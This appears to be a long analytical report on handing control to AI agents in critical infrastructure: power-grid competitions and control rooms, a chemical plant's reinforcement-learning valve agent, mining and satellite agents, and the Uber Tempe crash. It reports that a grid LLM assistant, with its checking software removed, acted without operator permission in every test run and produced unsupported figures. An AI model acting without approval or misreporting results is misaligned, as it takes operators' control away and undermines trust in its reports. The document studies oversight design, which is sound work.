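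Their main concerns were the limits of AI performance, data protection, accountability and safety, and a strong majority wanted robust regulation and supervision by EASA and the national authorities. They also feared that people would lose knowledge and ability if AI took over all or part of their tasks. Bainbridge raised the same concern long ago, and it matters for level 2, where the argument for holding pilots accountable depends on their being able to take over.

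*Putem avea încredere în zborurile de pasageri asistate de inteligența artificială?* (money.ro, 2026) reports that EASA has been preparing a 2026 survey to ask the general public how far they accept AI systems that make recommendations or decisions, and whether a human operator must be able to intervene at any moment. If respondents firmly say yes to the last question, their view would conflict with level 3, which restricts the operator's power to intervene at 3A and removes it at 3B.

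## Power grids: an agent that warns the operator when it is unsure

EASA wants an aircraft's AI to detect when its inputs fall outside the conditions it was approved for. In 2021, electrical engineers held a competition to test a related skill. On a simulated power grid, an AI agent had to warn a human operator some time before the agent failed. Since then, a few AI tools have reached real control rooms, nearly all as advisers.

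### What a grid operator does

The companies that run high-voltage grids, called transmission system operators, employ people to monitor power flows around the clock. Every line has a thermal limit, and if it carries too much current for too long, protective equipment disconnects it. Its power moves at once to neighbouring lines, which may then overload too. A chain of such failures can black out a whole region.

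Operators try to run the grid so that it can lose any one component without overloading the rest, a standard called N-1. Suppose two parallel lines can carry 100 megawatts each. Together they should carry only 100, because either may have to take the whole load. Koster (2025), in *Advancing Power Grid Decision-Making*, observed eight operators at TenneT, the Dutch transmission company, and found that they sometimes let the load reach 120 per cent of this secure level. At that load, each line in the example would carry 60 megawatts, and losing one would overload the other.

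An operator can relieve an overloaded line in two main ways. One is to change the grid's topology, by opening and closing switches so that the power takes another route. This costs very little, but there are far too many possible combinations to try by hand. The other is to change generation, usually by paying one plant to produce less and another to produce more. According to *Transmission Topology Optimization using accelerated MapElites* (2026), managing congestion cost Germany €2.9 billion in 2024, so a program that finds better switching plans could save a lot of money.

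Operators still make the final decision, partly because they are accountable for it. Koster found that they check a forecast against other systems before acting on it. They have good reason to, because the forecasts ran only every one to three hours and did not explain why a problem would occur. In one case, congestion appeared that no forecast had shown. A senior operator quickly isolated part of the grid, which temporarily put the system at more risk, and then had to search through several separate systems for the cause.

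The operator's authority also depends on the state of the grid. In an alert, operators ask a power plant to reduce its output and pay it if it won't do so for free. In an emergency, they can order the plant to do it. Even before a routine switching action, operators must check with staff on site, who could be in danger. An agent that took over the decision would need these powers and contacts as well as the skill to find a good plan.

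### The 2021 competition

The French transmission company RTE runs a series of competitions called "Learning to run a power network". Earlier rounds rewarded agents for keeping a simulated grid working without human help. The agents improved, but Marot (2022), in *Trustworthy, robust and adaptable AI assistant for grid operations*, judged them still far from good enough to work unsupervised or to be trusted by operators. The 2021 round, which attracted 100 participants, also required agents to warn the operator when they were unsure. *Learning to run a power network with trust* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021) describes that round's design and results.

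The simulated grid was a third of a standard 118-node test network. Each of the 24 test scenarios lasted up to a week, or 2,016 five-minute steps. At every step the agent received the flow on each line and the production and consumption at each node. It could choose from more than 70,000 switching actions and adjust the output of power plants. It could reconfigure only one substation per step, and then had to wait 15 minutes before changing the same equipment again. It could simulate an action's effect on the current state of the grid, but could not see future demand or failures.

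A separate program, the "opponent", disconnected one of ten lines about once a day, at random times, for two to eight hours. It chose heavily loaded lines more often. Any unmet demand counted as a blackout and ended the scenario.

When the agent had little confidence in its own actions, it was supposed to raise an alarm and name one of three regions where the trouble would start. Each alarm used up some of the operator's attention, which the organisers represented as a budget, α:

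- after a step with an alarm, α(t+1) = α(t) − κ
- after a step without one, α(t+1) = α(t) + μ, up to a maximum of A

They set κ to 1, A to 3 and μ to 1.5 per day, or about 0.005 per step. An agent with a full budget could therefore raise three alarms in a row, but needed 16 hours without an alarm to regain the budget for each one. With less than 1 in the budget, it could not raise an alarm.

The organisers wanted the alarm 35 minutes before a blackout, to give an operator time to study the problem. They ignored alarms in the last 10 minutes as too late and those more than an hour ahead as too vague. If the blackout came *d* minutes after a valid alarm, the alarm score was

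S = 100 × (1 − |35 − d| / 25) × F

where F was 1 if the agent named the right region and 0.67 if it did not. If there were several valid alarms, the best one counted. An agent that avoided a blackout altogether scored 100, and one that failed without a valid alarm scored −200. The total was 0.3 times the alarm score plus 0.7 times a score for the cost of running the grid.

### Too many alarms and too few

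Suppose a blackout occurs at 18:00. Four agents have a full budget at noon, and each earns 20 points for operating costs, which adds 0.7 × 20 = 14 to its total.

| Alarms raised | Budget just before 17:25 | Alarm score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12:00, 13:00 and 14:00 | 0.3 | −200 | −46 |
| None | 3.0 | −200 | −46 |
| 13:00 and 17:25, right region | 2.3 | 100 | 44 |
| 13:00 and 17:25, wrong region | 2.3 | 67 | 34 |

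The first agent raises an alarm whenever a line looks heavily loaded, so it has used up its alarm budget by the time it needs to warn of the blackout. The second never raises an alarm. Both score 90 points less than the third.

But the scoring does not directly penalize false alarms. If the first agent had prevented the blackout, it would have scored the full 100 despite interrupting the operator three times unnecessarily. An alarm also brings no help, because no simulated operator takes over. The competition therefore tested whether an agent could predict its own failure, but not whether a person could have used the warning to prevent it.

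### What the best agents did

The winner, xd_silly, scored 57.45 overall and 51.94 for its alarms. The runner-up, SupremaciaChina, scored 47.63 and 31.17, and the fifth-place entry's alarm score was below zero. The top two each completed 16 of the 24 weeks without a blackout. The winner gave a valid warning before five of its eight failures, and the runner-up before four of its eight. In six of the seven failures without a valid warning, the best-timed alarm came just 10 minutes before the blackout, often because the opponent had just disconnected an important line.

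The published scores for individual weeks are slightly higher than the printed formula gives. Under that formula, an alarm 40 minutes ahead that named the wrong region should earn about 54 points, but the results list 64. All the listed scores fit if the fraction in the formula is squared, which reduces the penalty for small timing errors.

The winner did better partly because it planned ahead, searching for sequences of up to four actions and raising an alarm only if none would relieve the overload. The runner-up reacted more readily to any overload, and its budget was below 1 for 10 per cent of the time, compared with 1.5 per cent for the winner. In one January week, the runner-up raised its last alarm 75 minutes before the blackout, too early to count, and had no budget for another. The winner got through the same evening with four switching actions, lasted almost to the end of the week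 and gave a valid warning before it failed. Some of the good timing was luck, however. In two other weeks, both agents' last alarms came at about the right moment because they had no budget left to raise more.

Marot and colleagues also tested a simple rule that raised an alarm whenever one line was out of service and another was overloaded. It gave a valid warning in 14 of 24 month-long scenarios when attached to an agent that did nothing, but in only 10 when attached to one that actively tried to fix problems. A better rule, which also simulated the loss of further lines, raised these figures to 21 and 13. A capable agent solves the easy problems itself, so the failures that remain are harder to predict, and warnings may not improve as agents do.

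*Fault Detection for agents on power grid topology optimization* (2024) used about 40,000 failures by three agents to train models that predict a collapse 25, 15 or 5 minutes ahead. The models were 87 per cent accurate at predicting whether failure was imminent. However, a warning five minutes ahead would have been worthless under the 2021 rules.

RTE also changed the scoring so that needless alerts lose points. In its 2023 environment, described in RTE's *Source code for grid2op.Reward.alertReward*, the agent indicates in advance which line losses it could not handle. If the opponent then disconnects a line and the agent survives the next 12 steps, the agent gains 1 point if it stayed quiet and loses 1 if it gave an alert. If a blackout follows, it gains 2 points if it gave an alert and loses 10 if it did not. For a blackout probability *p*, an alert is worth 2*p* − (1 − *p*) on average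 and silence is worth (1 − *p*) − 10*p*, so an alert scores better when *p* is above one in seven. A blackout the agent predicted still earns more than a quiet survival, so a designer needs another reward for preventing blackouts. In 2021, Marot and colleagues had looked for agents that failed on purpose to improve their alarm scores, and found none.

### How much of trust the competition measured

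The organisers based their account of trust on Charles Green's "Trust Equation", which he described in a book for professional advisers. It makes trust depend on credibility, reliability and intimacy. In the competition, credibility meant saying when and where a failure would begin, reliability meant running the grid well and predicting when that would stop, and intimacy meant respecting the attention budget.

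Of these, the competition measured reliability best. It tested whether an agent kept the grid running and whether its alarms preceded a failure by a useful interval. It measured credibility less thoroughly. An operator who receives a time and one of three regions knows where to look, but not why the agent expects trouble or what it has already tried.

Intimacy was almost entirely an assumption, because no human operators took part. Marot and colleagues write that a relevant warning should strengthen the relationship and an irrelevant one weaken it, yet their formula deducts the same amount for both. The formula also assumes that attention recovers at a constant rate, day and night, whether the operator is idle or already dealing with two other problems. The organisers also chose the 35-minute figure, and said they might adjust it. The budget is a sensible way to make programmers think about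 interruptions, but it can't show whether operators would reach calibrated trust.

The organisers found the two best agents reliable, but said the agents mostly failed on credibility and took too little account of the operator's limited attention. They concluded that neither agent was trustworthy enough yet.

### Tests with real operators

TenneT has since become one of the first transmission companies to put an AI tool into a control room. The tool, GridOptions, offers several switching plans for up to 24 hours ahead, with the advantages and disadvantages of each, so operators can compare plans instead of just accepting or rejecting one. *Graph Neural Networks for Transmission Grid Topology Control* (2025) reports that the tool showed even simple plans could reduce congestion on lines by 10 to 20 per cent.

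*User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool* (Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of GridOptions with all eight senior operators who used it. Every operator completed the set tasks, four of them without help. Trust averaged 69 out of 100. Three operators also rated usability at 92 and workload at zero. The workload rating reflects the calm test conditions more than the job, and the researchers had picked two of the three operators because they already used the tool so well.

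The more serious gap is that the tool never gave poor advice during the test. If the operator makes every decision, safety depends on how well the operator can spot a bad plan, and nobody has yet measured that for GridOptions. Viebahn and colleagues leave it for further tests.

GridOptions also cannot warn operators when it is unsure, which was the focus of the 2021 competition. In *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures*, Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues (2025) say that it still needs a measure of its own uncertainty, and suggest an alert when it recommends an action it has not recommended before. They describe three arrangements: the AI advises and the person acts, the two share decisions and actions, or the AI runs whole routines under a person's direction. GridOptions offers only the first. Leyli-abadi and colleagues want it to prove itself as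 an adviser before TenneT tries the other arrangements, so that operators have time to learn what it does well.

That framework comes from AI4REALNET, a European project that runs until March 2027 and includes RTE and TenneT. Its control-room software, AINETUS, combines learning agents with functions that predict when an agent will fail, making it the competition's closest successor. *AINETUS* (Bessa, 2026) describes a plan to integrate the parts on a machine at RTE in April 2026 and states that humans remain accountable. CORDIS's *AI for REAL-world NETwork operation* lists 62 measures for evaluating such systems, including workload and trust, so later trials may replace some of the competition's assumptions with data.

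Elsewhere, AI is mostly used in planning. Operational planners at two European companies are testing the optimiser described in *Transmission Topology Optimization using accelerated MapElites*. NESO, which operates the grid in Great Britain, found tools of this kind partly developed and in use at 13 transmission companies. In most cases a support team runs the simulations and then advises the operators. This gives people time to examine a plan, but it helps little with the kind of sudden failures that the agents could not handle in 2021.

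### Assistants built on language models

Several groups now use language models to let operators ask grid software questions in ordinary language. GridCompanion, from the German research institute Fraunhofer IOSB-AST, helps staff analyse data but does not intervene in the grid (VDE, 2026). The American research institute EPRI (2026) has an early demonstration of an assistant that explains alarms at a single substation.

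*A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin* (Mylonas, Foti and Varvarigos, 2026) describes the assistant with the most explicit limits on its authority. The assistant works on a digital twin of the Greek transmission grid, a computer model supplied with operational measurements. The language model can only propose actions from an approved list. Separate software checks each proposal and blocks any action with side effects, such as changing the state of the system or sending a notification, until an operator approves it. Each approval is valid once, and only for that exact action. The same software copies every number in an answer directly from the simulation results, so the language model cannot invent one.

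In 1,416 test runs with four language models, no action escaped these checks. When the researchers removed the checking software, the same model acted without permission in all 45 runs that required it, and the simulation supported the numbers in only 39 per cent of its answers. Evidently, telling a model to ask first cannot replace software that forces it to ask. Mylonas and colleagues compared seven earlier grid assistants and found no mention of compulsory human approval in their published descriptions, although some may have an approval step that their designers did not describe.

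The agents of 2021 were meant to call for help when their confidence was low, whereas this assistant stops for the operator when an action is on a list, regardless of the model's confidence. A list is much easier to enforce, but it gives no warning when a harmless-looking analysis is wrong, and the assistant failed about 6 per cent of its tasks in the main test.

### The Swiss system that acts without approval

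One AI system in a European control room does act on its own. Swissgrid, the Swiss transmission company, must keep generation and consumption in balance at every moment, and buys "control energy" from power producers and others to correct any difference. Its AI system, the Optimizer, predicts how much is needed, selects the cheapest offers and activates them automatically. According to Steiner's *Artificial intelligence in grid operations*, it went into full operation between January and May 2025. Operators watch the overall situation and regularly check the results, which puts the system at about step 7 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale.

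The Optimizer at first only recommended actions to operators, and it nearly failed in that role. Operators who had activated control energy for decades doubted that a machine could do it better. Keeping a person in charge of every decision also made the tool so slow to use that it created more work than it saved, and operators hardly used it. Swissgrid brought in interns to operate it until the automatic version was ready.

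Activating control energy also suits automation better than rerouting power does. Operators do it repeatedly, and a poor choice often only wastes money, whereas a bad switching action can start a cascade of failures. Steiner, who works in communications at Swissgrid, gives no error rates and does not explain what happens when the Optimizer's predictions are uncertain. The case shows that a company was willing to give the system this authority, but provides much less evidence about how safely the system uses it.

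### Who retrains an agent when the grid changes

Grids change constantly as companies add lines, wind farms and large consumers. After such changes, an optimiser that searches for plans with a simulator mainly needs an up-to-date model of the grid, which the transmission company has to maintain anyway. An agent trained by reinforcement learning learned its behaviour on the old grid, so it may need retraining before anyone can rely on it again.

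RTE's competitions tested a mild form of this problem. In a 2020 round, agents trained with five mixes of energy sources and then faced four others, one of which had more renewable energy than any in training. The grid stayed the same, so the test showed little about what happens when a company builds a new line or substation.

Swissgrid's own specialists developed the Optimizer and continue to improve it, so it is fairly clear who maintains it. It is less clear who will maintain AINETUS. The project planned its last release for March 2027, when its funding ends, and Bessa says only that the partners have an interest in continuing the work. The software is open source, so any transmission company can adapt it, but the company will need its own staff to retrain the agents and test them on its grid.

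Leyli-abadi and colleagues also want the AI to learn from operators' actions and feedback. In aviation, EASA does not allow this during operations. A grid company that allows it will have to decide who checks the new version before it advises anyone. The failure predictor will need checking too, because it learned from an earlier agent's mistakes and the retrained agent may make different ones.

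## A chemical plant: handing two valves to a learning agent

The agents in RTE's competitions ran only simulated grids. In January 2022, an agent trained by reinforcement learning took direct control of two valves at a chemical plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, and it still sets them. The plant belonged to the chemical company JSR until April 2022, when JSR sold that part of its business, which became ENEOS Materials. The Japanese firm Yokogawa, which makes industrial control systems, supplied the AI.

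### Why operators still set two valves by hand

The valves belong to a distillation column, a tall vessel that separates liquids by boiling them. This one extracts butadiene, an ingredient of synthetic rubber, from other hydrocarbons that boil at nearly the same temperature. Waste heat supplies some of the energy, and steam, which takes fuel to make, supplies the rest. Operators wanted to use as much waste heat as possible but had to keep the liquid in the column at a steady level, because fluctuations can spoil the product. Sudden cooling from rain or snow could upset this balance. According to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, operators adjusted the two valves about every 15 minutes.

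Most of the process already ran automatically, using standard methods on a distributed control system, the network of computers that runs a plant's valves and pumps. Proportional-integral-derivative (PID) control adjusts a valve according to how far a reading is from its target, how that error has built up and how fast it is changing. Advanced process control (APC) adds a mathematical model that predicts how the process will respond, and adjusts the PID targets accordingly. According to Yokogawa (2022), PID cannot handle several outside disturbances or frequent target changes, and APC has difficulty with rapid vaporisation and major changes in materials or machinery.

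The plant's staff had tried and failed to automate the two valves with these methods, so people still operated them by hand, a leftover task of the kind Bainbridge described. Yoshiro Sakura, a production technology manager at ENEOS Materials, told a Yokogawa conference in 2026 that the company had looked for such a task and did not want to replace controls that already worked. This choice was cautious, but it also means that the AI only had to do better than manual control.

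### How the agent learns

Yokogawa and the Nara Institute of Science and Technology developed the algorithm, Factorial Kernel Dynamic Policy Programming (FKDPP), in 2018. They adapted it from a method for training robots with many joints. *Factorial Kernel Dynamic Policy Programming for Vinyl Acetate Monomer Plant Model Control* (2018) applied it to a simulated plant that makes vinyl acetate, an ingredient of glues and paints. *Scalable reinforcement learning for plant-wide control of vinyl acetate monomer process* (2020) tested a close variant on the same process.

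The agent repeatedly observes a state, takes an action and receives a reward. At Yokkaichi, the state includes readings from the column and the outdoor temperature, and the actions are settings for the two valves. In an interview for Chemical Processing's *AI Technology Autonomously Optimizes Complex Chemical Processes* (2025), Karthik Gopalakrishnan of Yokogawa says the agent gains reward as the process moves towards the desired outcome and loses it as the process moves away. The designers have to decide how much extra steam a steadier level is worth, because the agent will make whatever trade-off they reward. Takamitsu Matsubara, the Nara professor whose laboratory developed the robot method, calls reward design the key to reinforcement learning. The companies' announcements do not give the weights used in the reward.

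The algorithm builds on dynamic policy programming, a general method that Mohammad Azar, Vicenç Gómez and Hilbert Kappen published in 2012. In that method, the agent keeps a score Ψ(*s*, *a*) for each action *a* in each state *s*, and picks actions with higher scores more often:

probability of *a* in state *s* ∝ exp(η × Ψ(*s*, *a*))

When an action brings a reward *r* and leads to a new state *s′*, the agent revises the score:

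new Ψ(*s*, *a*) = Ψ(*s*, *a*) − V(*s*) + *r* + γ × V(*s′*)

Here V(*s*) is the average score of the actions in state *s*, weighted by how likely the agent is to pick each one. The number γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much weight later rewards get, and η sets how strongly the agent favors actions with high scores.

Suppose that η is 1, that opening a valve slightly and closing it slightly start with equal scores, and that opening turns out one point better in each of two comparisons. As its lead grows from 0 to 1 to 2, the agent's probability of choosing it rises from 50 to 73 to 88 per cent. If a third comparison misleadingly favours closing by one point, the probability falls back to 73 per cent, so the agent still prefers to open the valve. An algorithm that used only the latest comparison would have switched to closing it. Because the agent still counts earlier comparisons, it can learn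 steadily from a few noisy trials.

The "factorial" part of the algorithm scores each valve's settings separately. With twenty valves and five settings each, the agent scores 100 settings instead of about 95 trillion combinations. This matters far more for a whole plant than for two valves, which have only ten settings and 25 combinations. The "kernel" part measures how similar two states are, so what the agent learns on a cold, wet morning also affects its choices on a slightly colder one.

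According to Chemical Processing, the agent needs only 30 learning trials. Yokogawa (2023) quotes Matsubara as saying that the reduction in trials made commercial use feasible. But that count excludes much of the human work. *Alleviating parameter-tuning burden in reinforcement learning for large-scale process control*, a later paper on the same simulated process, says that people setting up such an algorithm spend a large part of their time adjusting its parameters by trial and error. Gopalakrishnan expects a typical project to take one to two years, because engineers have to test and validate the agent before it is used in a real plant.

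A penalty in the reward also cannot guarantee that the agent stays within a safe limit, since the agent may accept the penalty if it expects a larger gain. *Optimizing Operation Recipes with Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Interpretable Control* (2025) calls hard constraints a major challenge in process control, and a review, *Recent Advances in Reinforcement Learning for Chemical Process Control* (2025), stresses the need to build in safety constraints. Engineers at Yokkaichi dealt with this by putting limits around the agent.

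### From the simulator to direct control

The project ran from August 2020 to February 2022 with a subsidy from Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry. It transferred authority in stages:

| Stage | Who chose the real valve settings | Who entered them |
|---|---|---|
| Training on a simulator | Operators | Operators |
| Checks against past and live data | Operators | Operators |
| Six months of proposals | Operators, accepting or refusing the agent's proposals | Operators |
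| Direct control from 17 January 2022 | The agent, within fixed limits | The agent |

Engineers built a simulator from the plant's design information and operating data, so the agent could make its early mistakes in simulation. They then compared its choices with past records to check whether its control was stable and how it responded to problems. With live data, they also checked whether the product would meet its specification and whether veteran operators were satisfied with the agent's instructions. If its behaviour was hard to explain or its energy savings were unclear, they trained it further.

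For the next six months, operators reviewed the agent's proposals and typed the ones they accepted into the control system. This is step 4 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, where the computer recommends one option and the person carries it out. At one proposal every 15 minutes, a team working around the clock would have reviewed about 17,500. Typing a number takes more effort than clicking a button, which may have discouraged the automatic approval that worries Feng and colleagues. Sakura says the long review reduced the risk and helped operators understand and trust the model.

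Operators could refuse any proposal that looked odd, so they may not have seen the results of the agent's strangest choices until it took over the valves. The agent then controlled them for 35 days (840 hours), and Control Global reports no manual takeover and no product outside specification. After a scheduled shutdown, the test continued for almost a year, and in March 2023 the companies announced that ENEOS Materials would formally adopt the system.

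### Who could stop the agent

Operators could stop the agent and return to normal operation of the control system, setting the two valves by hand again. Fixed rules restricted what the agent could do. The plant's alarms stayed active, as did its interlocks, which block an operation unless certain conditions hold. The control system also remained connected to separate emergency shutdown and fire protection equipment. Sakura said the AI model was "never the only safety barrier". The companies had also planned how to respond if the AI malfunctioned.

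These protections guard much better against accidents than against a poor product. An emergency shutdown can stop a dangerous process, but it will not detect that the agent is wasting steam or letting quality slip, so someone still has to watch for those problems.

In Yokogawa's *“A world's first” is now routine*, a member of the plant's production staff recalls several phone calls during the 35 days from operators asking if it was OK to stop the AI. They were nervous because it moved the valves in ways they had not thought of. According to another answer in the same interview, the plant had no worries at all, because staff could stop the AI if things went wrong.

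The operators could stop the agent, but some of them evidently did not feel free to do so without phoning to ask. The record of 35 days without a takeover therefore reflects the operators' restraint and whatever they heard on the phone, as well as the agent's performance. A rule that anyone could stop the agent without permission would have made the test more convincing. It would also have been safer, because in a faster process an operator may not have time for a phone call.

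According to the interview, operators now feel comfortable leaving the valves to the agent. They have also learned from it, because it coordinates both valves at once, which they say a person cannot do. They came to trust it by watching it work, first as an adviser and then in control. But the companies do not say whether the agent warns operators when conditions are unfamiliar, the skill that the 2021 grid competition tested. Yokogawa lists "explainable operation" among the algorithm's benefits but does not say what an operator sees. One member of staff calls the current model 100 per cent reliable, which no record of past operation can justify. Calibrated trust would allow for weather or a fault that the agent has not encountered before.

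The manual fallback may also weaken over time. Operators used to get practice by adjusting the valves every 15 minutes, but newer staff may never have set them by hand. This loss of practice is one of the ironies of automation. Yokogawa considers it a benefit that the plant no longer needs highly experienced operators for this work, and ENEOS Materials expects many experienced staff to retire. The published accounts do not mention regular practice at manual control, which the plant would need to keep the fallback usable after more than four years of automatic operation.

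### Maintenance and the return to an older model

The companies agreed in writing how to divide the work of the 2022 test. JSR supplied the plant, its data and the problem to solve, and judged whether the system was safe and valid. Yokogawa built and maintained the AI. Both worked on connecting it to the control system. The teams met online every week, and Yokogawa commented daily on the data it received.

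This arrangement left the judgement about safety to the company whose staff and equipment were at risk, but did not specify who would be responsible for an accident. The plant could stop the agent, but it depended on its supplier to explain and correct the agent's behaviour. It is reasonable to hold a plant in that position responsible for its decision to keep the agent running, but less so for a training flaw that only the supplier could have found.

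The two companies' accounts of the period after the scheduled shutdown in early 2022 do not quite agree. The interview article says that a new, more stable version of the model went into use in April 2022, after Yokogawa had modified it using information about the agent's behaviour and analyses from the plant. But Yokogawa (2023) says that the same model could remain in use after changes to the plant during the shutdown, and presents this as a sign of robustness. Both statements can be true if the old model still worked and Yokogawa replaced it with a better one anyway. If so, the year of stable operation is mostly evidence for the new model, and weaker evidence of how an unchanged model copes with drift.

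When Yokogawa interviewed the plant's staff, they were developing another version of the model and said they could go straight back to the current one if it did not work. This makes trying an improvement much less risky. However, the old model must still suit the plant, and an engineer who has just changed the equipment would need to check that before relying on it. Sakura says the AI has run through several years of regular shutdowns and maintenance without any problems related to the model.

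### What the reported results are worth

ENEOS Materials and Yokogawa report that the agent cut steam use and the related carbon dioxide emissions by 40 per cent compared with manual control. It kept the liquid within 5 per cent of its target level, and staff hope to reduce that to about 2 per cent. It worked through a year in which the outdoor temperature varied by about 40°C.

All these figures come from the supplier and its customer. The 40 per cent saving applies to the steam previously used to maintain the liquid level, not to the whole plant's steam use. Gopalakrishnan says that the customer, ENEOS Materials, calculated it. This makes the figure somewhat more credible, since the company has its own steam bills, but it had also announced the project's success jointly with Yokogawa. The accounts do not report how steady the level was under manual control, so outsiders cannot tell how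 much the agent improved it. They also do not compare the agent with a newly designed conventional controller.

Independent measurements are missing. Automation World repeated the companies' claims about the 2022 test, and the Control Global article appeared in coverage that Yokogawa sponsored. Yokogawa (2025) announced that an outside panel of engineers had given the algorithm an industry prize, but the panel judged an application and did not test the plant. The managers who led the project at Yokogawa and JSR had both served on the committee that wrote the government guidelines on AI reliability in plant safety. Their experience probably made the handover more careful, but it also means that the people best placed to judge the result had helped produce it.

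The most persuasive evidence may be that the plant has kept the agent running for more than four years. A company would be unlikely to keep using an agent that regularly produced unsellable butadiene. Continued use is much weaker evidence about rare failures, which may not have occurred yet.

### Larger deployments in 2025 and 2026

Yokogawa has since moved from two valves to a larger process. In October 2025, it announced that several coordinated agents were controlling acid gas removal at the oil company Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. Hydrocarbon Engineering's *Aramco and Yokogawa announce major AI milestone* describes a similar handover, in which Yokogawa trained the agents on a simulator, evaluated them, connected them to the plant's existing safety functions and extended their control in three phases. Cook (2025) reports that the plant used 10 to 15 per cent less steam and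 amine, the chemical that absorbs the unwanted gases, and about 5 per cent less electricity.

These figures also come from the companies, and a detailed evaluation was still under way when they announced the project. Unlike Yokkaichi, this project uses several agents, and each agent's actions change the conditions the others face. An operator who stops one agent therefore needs to know how the rest will respond, which the brief reports do not describe.

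Gopalakrishnan also describes a trial at a Japanese brewery, where the algorithm shortened fermentation from 336 hours to 240. A mistake there might ruin a batch of beer, so a brewery is a much easier place to experiment than a gas plant.

Yokogawa's *「AI制御」に対応し「AI推定」機能を搭載した「CENTUM R7.02」を開発・発売* (2026) announced that AI functions would become standard in CENTUM, the company's main control system, from 19 November 2026. The new version also supports control by AI. This should make agents easier to install, but plants will still need time to check the agents' proposals and train their operators. At Yokkaichi, operators checked proposals for six months before the agent took control.

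### A mine that sets autonomy by situation

The Yokkaichi agent had one narrow task, so the plant could move it from advice to control in one step. A system with many tasks may need a different level of autonomy for each. *Autonomous intelligence for mining productivity* (Guerin, Dehoux and Nakhla, 2026) describes such a system, EI2ROC, which the mining company Eramet has tested at one of its sites. It uses language models to help dispatchers, who coordinate the trucks and shovels in an open-pit mine. One model receives a dispatcher's question and passes parts of it to specialised agents, which analyse equipment performance and haulage.

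The mine can give each agent one of three levels of autonomy in each type of situation. In suggestion mode, the agent proposes and the dispatcher decides. In approval mode, the agent acts once the dispatcher agrees. In automatic mode, it acts alone, but takes only reversible actions that people have authorised beforehand. An agent might reorder a routine report by itself, but only advise when a storm approaches. Conventional systems still handle fast control of machinery.

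Guerin and colleagues also propose a different standard of proof for each mode. An adviser only has to do better than a dispatcher working without help. In approval mode, they want the agent to complete at least 90 per cent of tasks and follow a correct sequence of steps in at least 85 per cent. Below 85 per cent, they argue, a dispatcher would have to work through the whole problem again to check the answer, so approval would save no time. The numbers are provisional, but this is a useful way to decide when a human check is still worth having. They say the numbers are consistent with an industrial safety standard that tolerates at most one dangerous failure in 100 demands. A 10 per cent failure rate is ten times that limit, so it is acceptable only if most of the failures are harmless or the dispatcher catches them.

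There is much less evidence for the prototype than for the chemical plant, and there was no controlled evaluation. Tests from April to June 2026 involved a few dispatchers and several dozen questions, and cost less than $20 in model fees. The four questions that the paper reports in detail were requests for analyses, such as a weekly performance review, and took 70 to 130 seconds to answer.

The mine system's safety arrangements are also weaker than Yokkaichi's. The design includes an independent check of each result against health and safety rules, but the prototype does not yet enforce it. Dangerous or irreversible actions go to a person only if someone has set the autonomy levels correctly. If an engineer gave the agent too much freedom at Yokkaichi, the interlocks would still work, but the same mistake at the mine could remove the main protection.

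### A satellite agent that never took command

Staged handover is harder when nobody can walk over to the machine and switch to manual control. *Toward Trusted Onboard Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Whitney and Melville, 2025) proposes six phases for handing control of a small satellite to an agent. Engineers first train and test the agent on a simulated copy of the satellite, then examine its choices in ways that operators can understand. Next they test its connections on a model on the ground and on the satellite in orbit. In the last two phases, the agent recommends actions for people to approve one by one, then acts alone within types of action that people have approved in advance.

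Whitney and Melville carried out the first four phases but not the last two. Their agent could choose to drift, turn the solar panels towards the Sun, or slow the spinning wheels that control the satellite's direction. Training rewarded it for the proportion of time it kept the satellite working. When they tested it on simple cases, such as a nearly empty battery, its choices looked random. After they made the simulation harder by reducing the battery's capacity and the wheels' maximum speed, the agent settled into drifting whatever the conditions.

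They nevertheless ran the agent on the satellite, where it received live data and recorded what it would have done but could not issue commands. The test exposed faults unrelated to the agent's training. Some measurements, including wheel speeds, had arrived in the wrong columns, and some units differed from those in the simulation. The team had also stopped sending down some of the data to save bandwidth, so it could no longer reliably match the agent's choices to the conditions it had faced. None of these errors endangered the satellite, because the agent could not control it.

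Testing a poor agent in orbit was therefore reasonable, but the phases protect a satellite only if an agent that fails one cannot advance to real authority. Whitney and Melville plan to repeat the earlier phases until the agent passes. They also suggest that operators could approve some kinds of action to run automatically while continuing to review others, much as the mine does. Nobody has tested that step on this satellite, or had to decide what the satellite should do if it loses contact with the ground just after an operator rejects a recommendation.

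## Supervised driving: when the person's only task is to watch

At Yokkaichi, operators had time to make a phone call before stopping an agent they doubted, but a person supervising a car in traffic has only a few seconds to intervene. On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, a 49-year-old pedestrian, in Tempe, Arizona. The car's operator was looking down for most of the few seconds available to intervene.

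The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent US agency that investigates accidents but does not assign legal blame, reconstructed the case from the car's data and video in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

### Six seconds in Tempe

Uber had fitted the car, a Volvo XC90, with its own driving system, which used radar, cameras and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light). On routes Uber had mapped, the system did all the driving. One operator sat at the wheel. Her job was to watch the road and the system, keep her hands above the wheel and her foot above the brake, take over in an emergency, and record unusual events on a tablet.

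The system had been driving for 19 minutes and the car was travelling at about 44 mph (71 km/h) in the right-hand lane when Herzberg crossed from the left, pushing a bicycle. There was no pedestrian crossing there.

| Seconds before impact | Software's classification of Herzberg | Path the software predicted | Car and operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | Operator is already looking down |
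| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary | No response |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary | No response |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane | No response |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between next lane and stationary | Car plans to slow for a right turn |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | No response |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane | No response |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | Car plans to steer around her |
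| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's lane | Car holds back its brakes; operator looks up about 0.2 seconds later |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's lane | Alert sounds; car plans to slow gradually |
| 0.02 | No change | No change | Operator turns the wheel |

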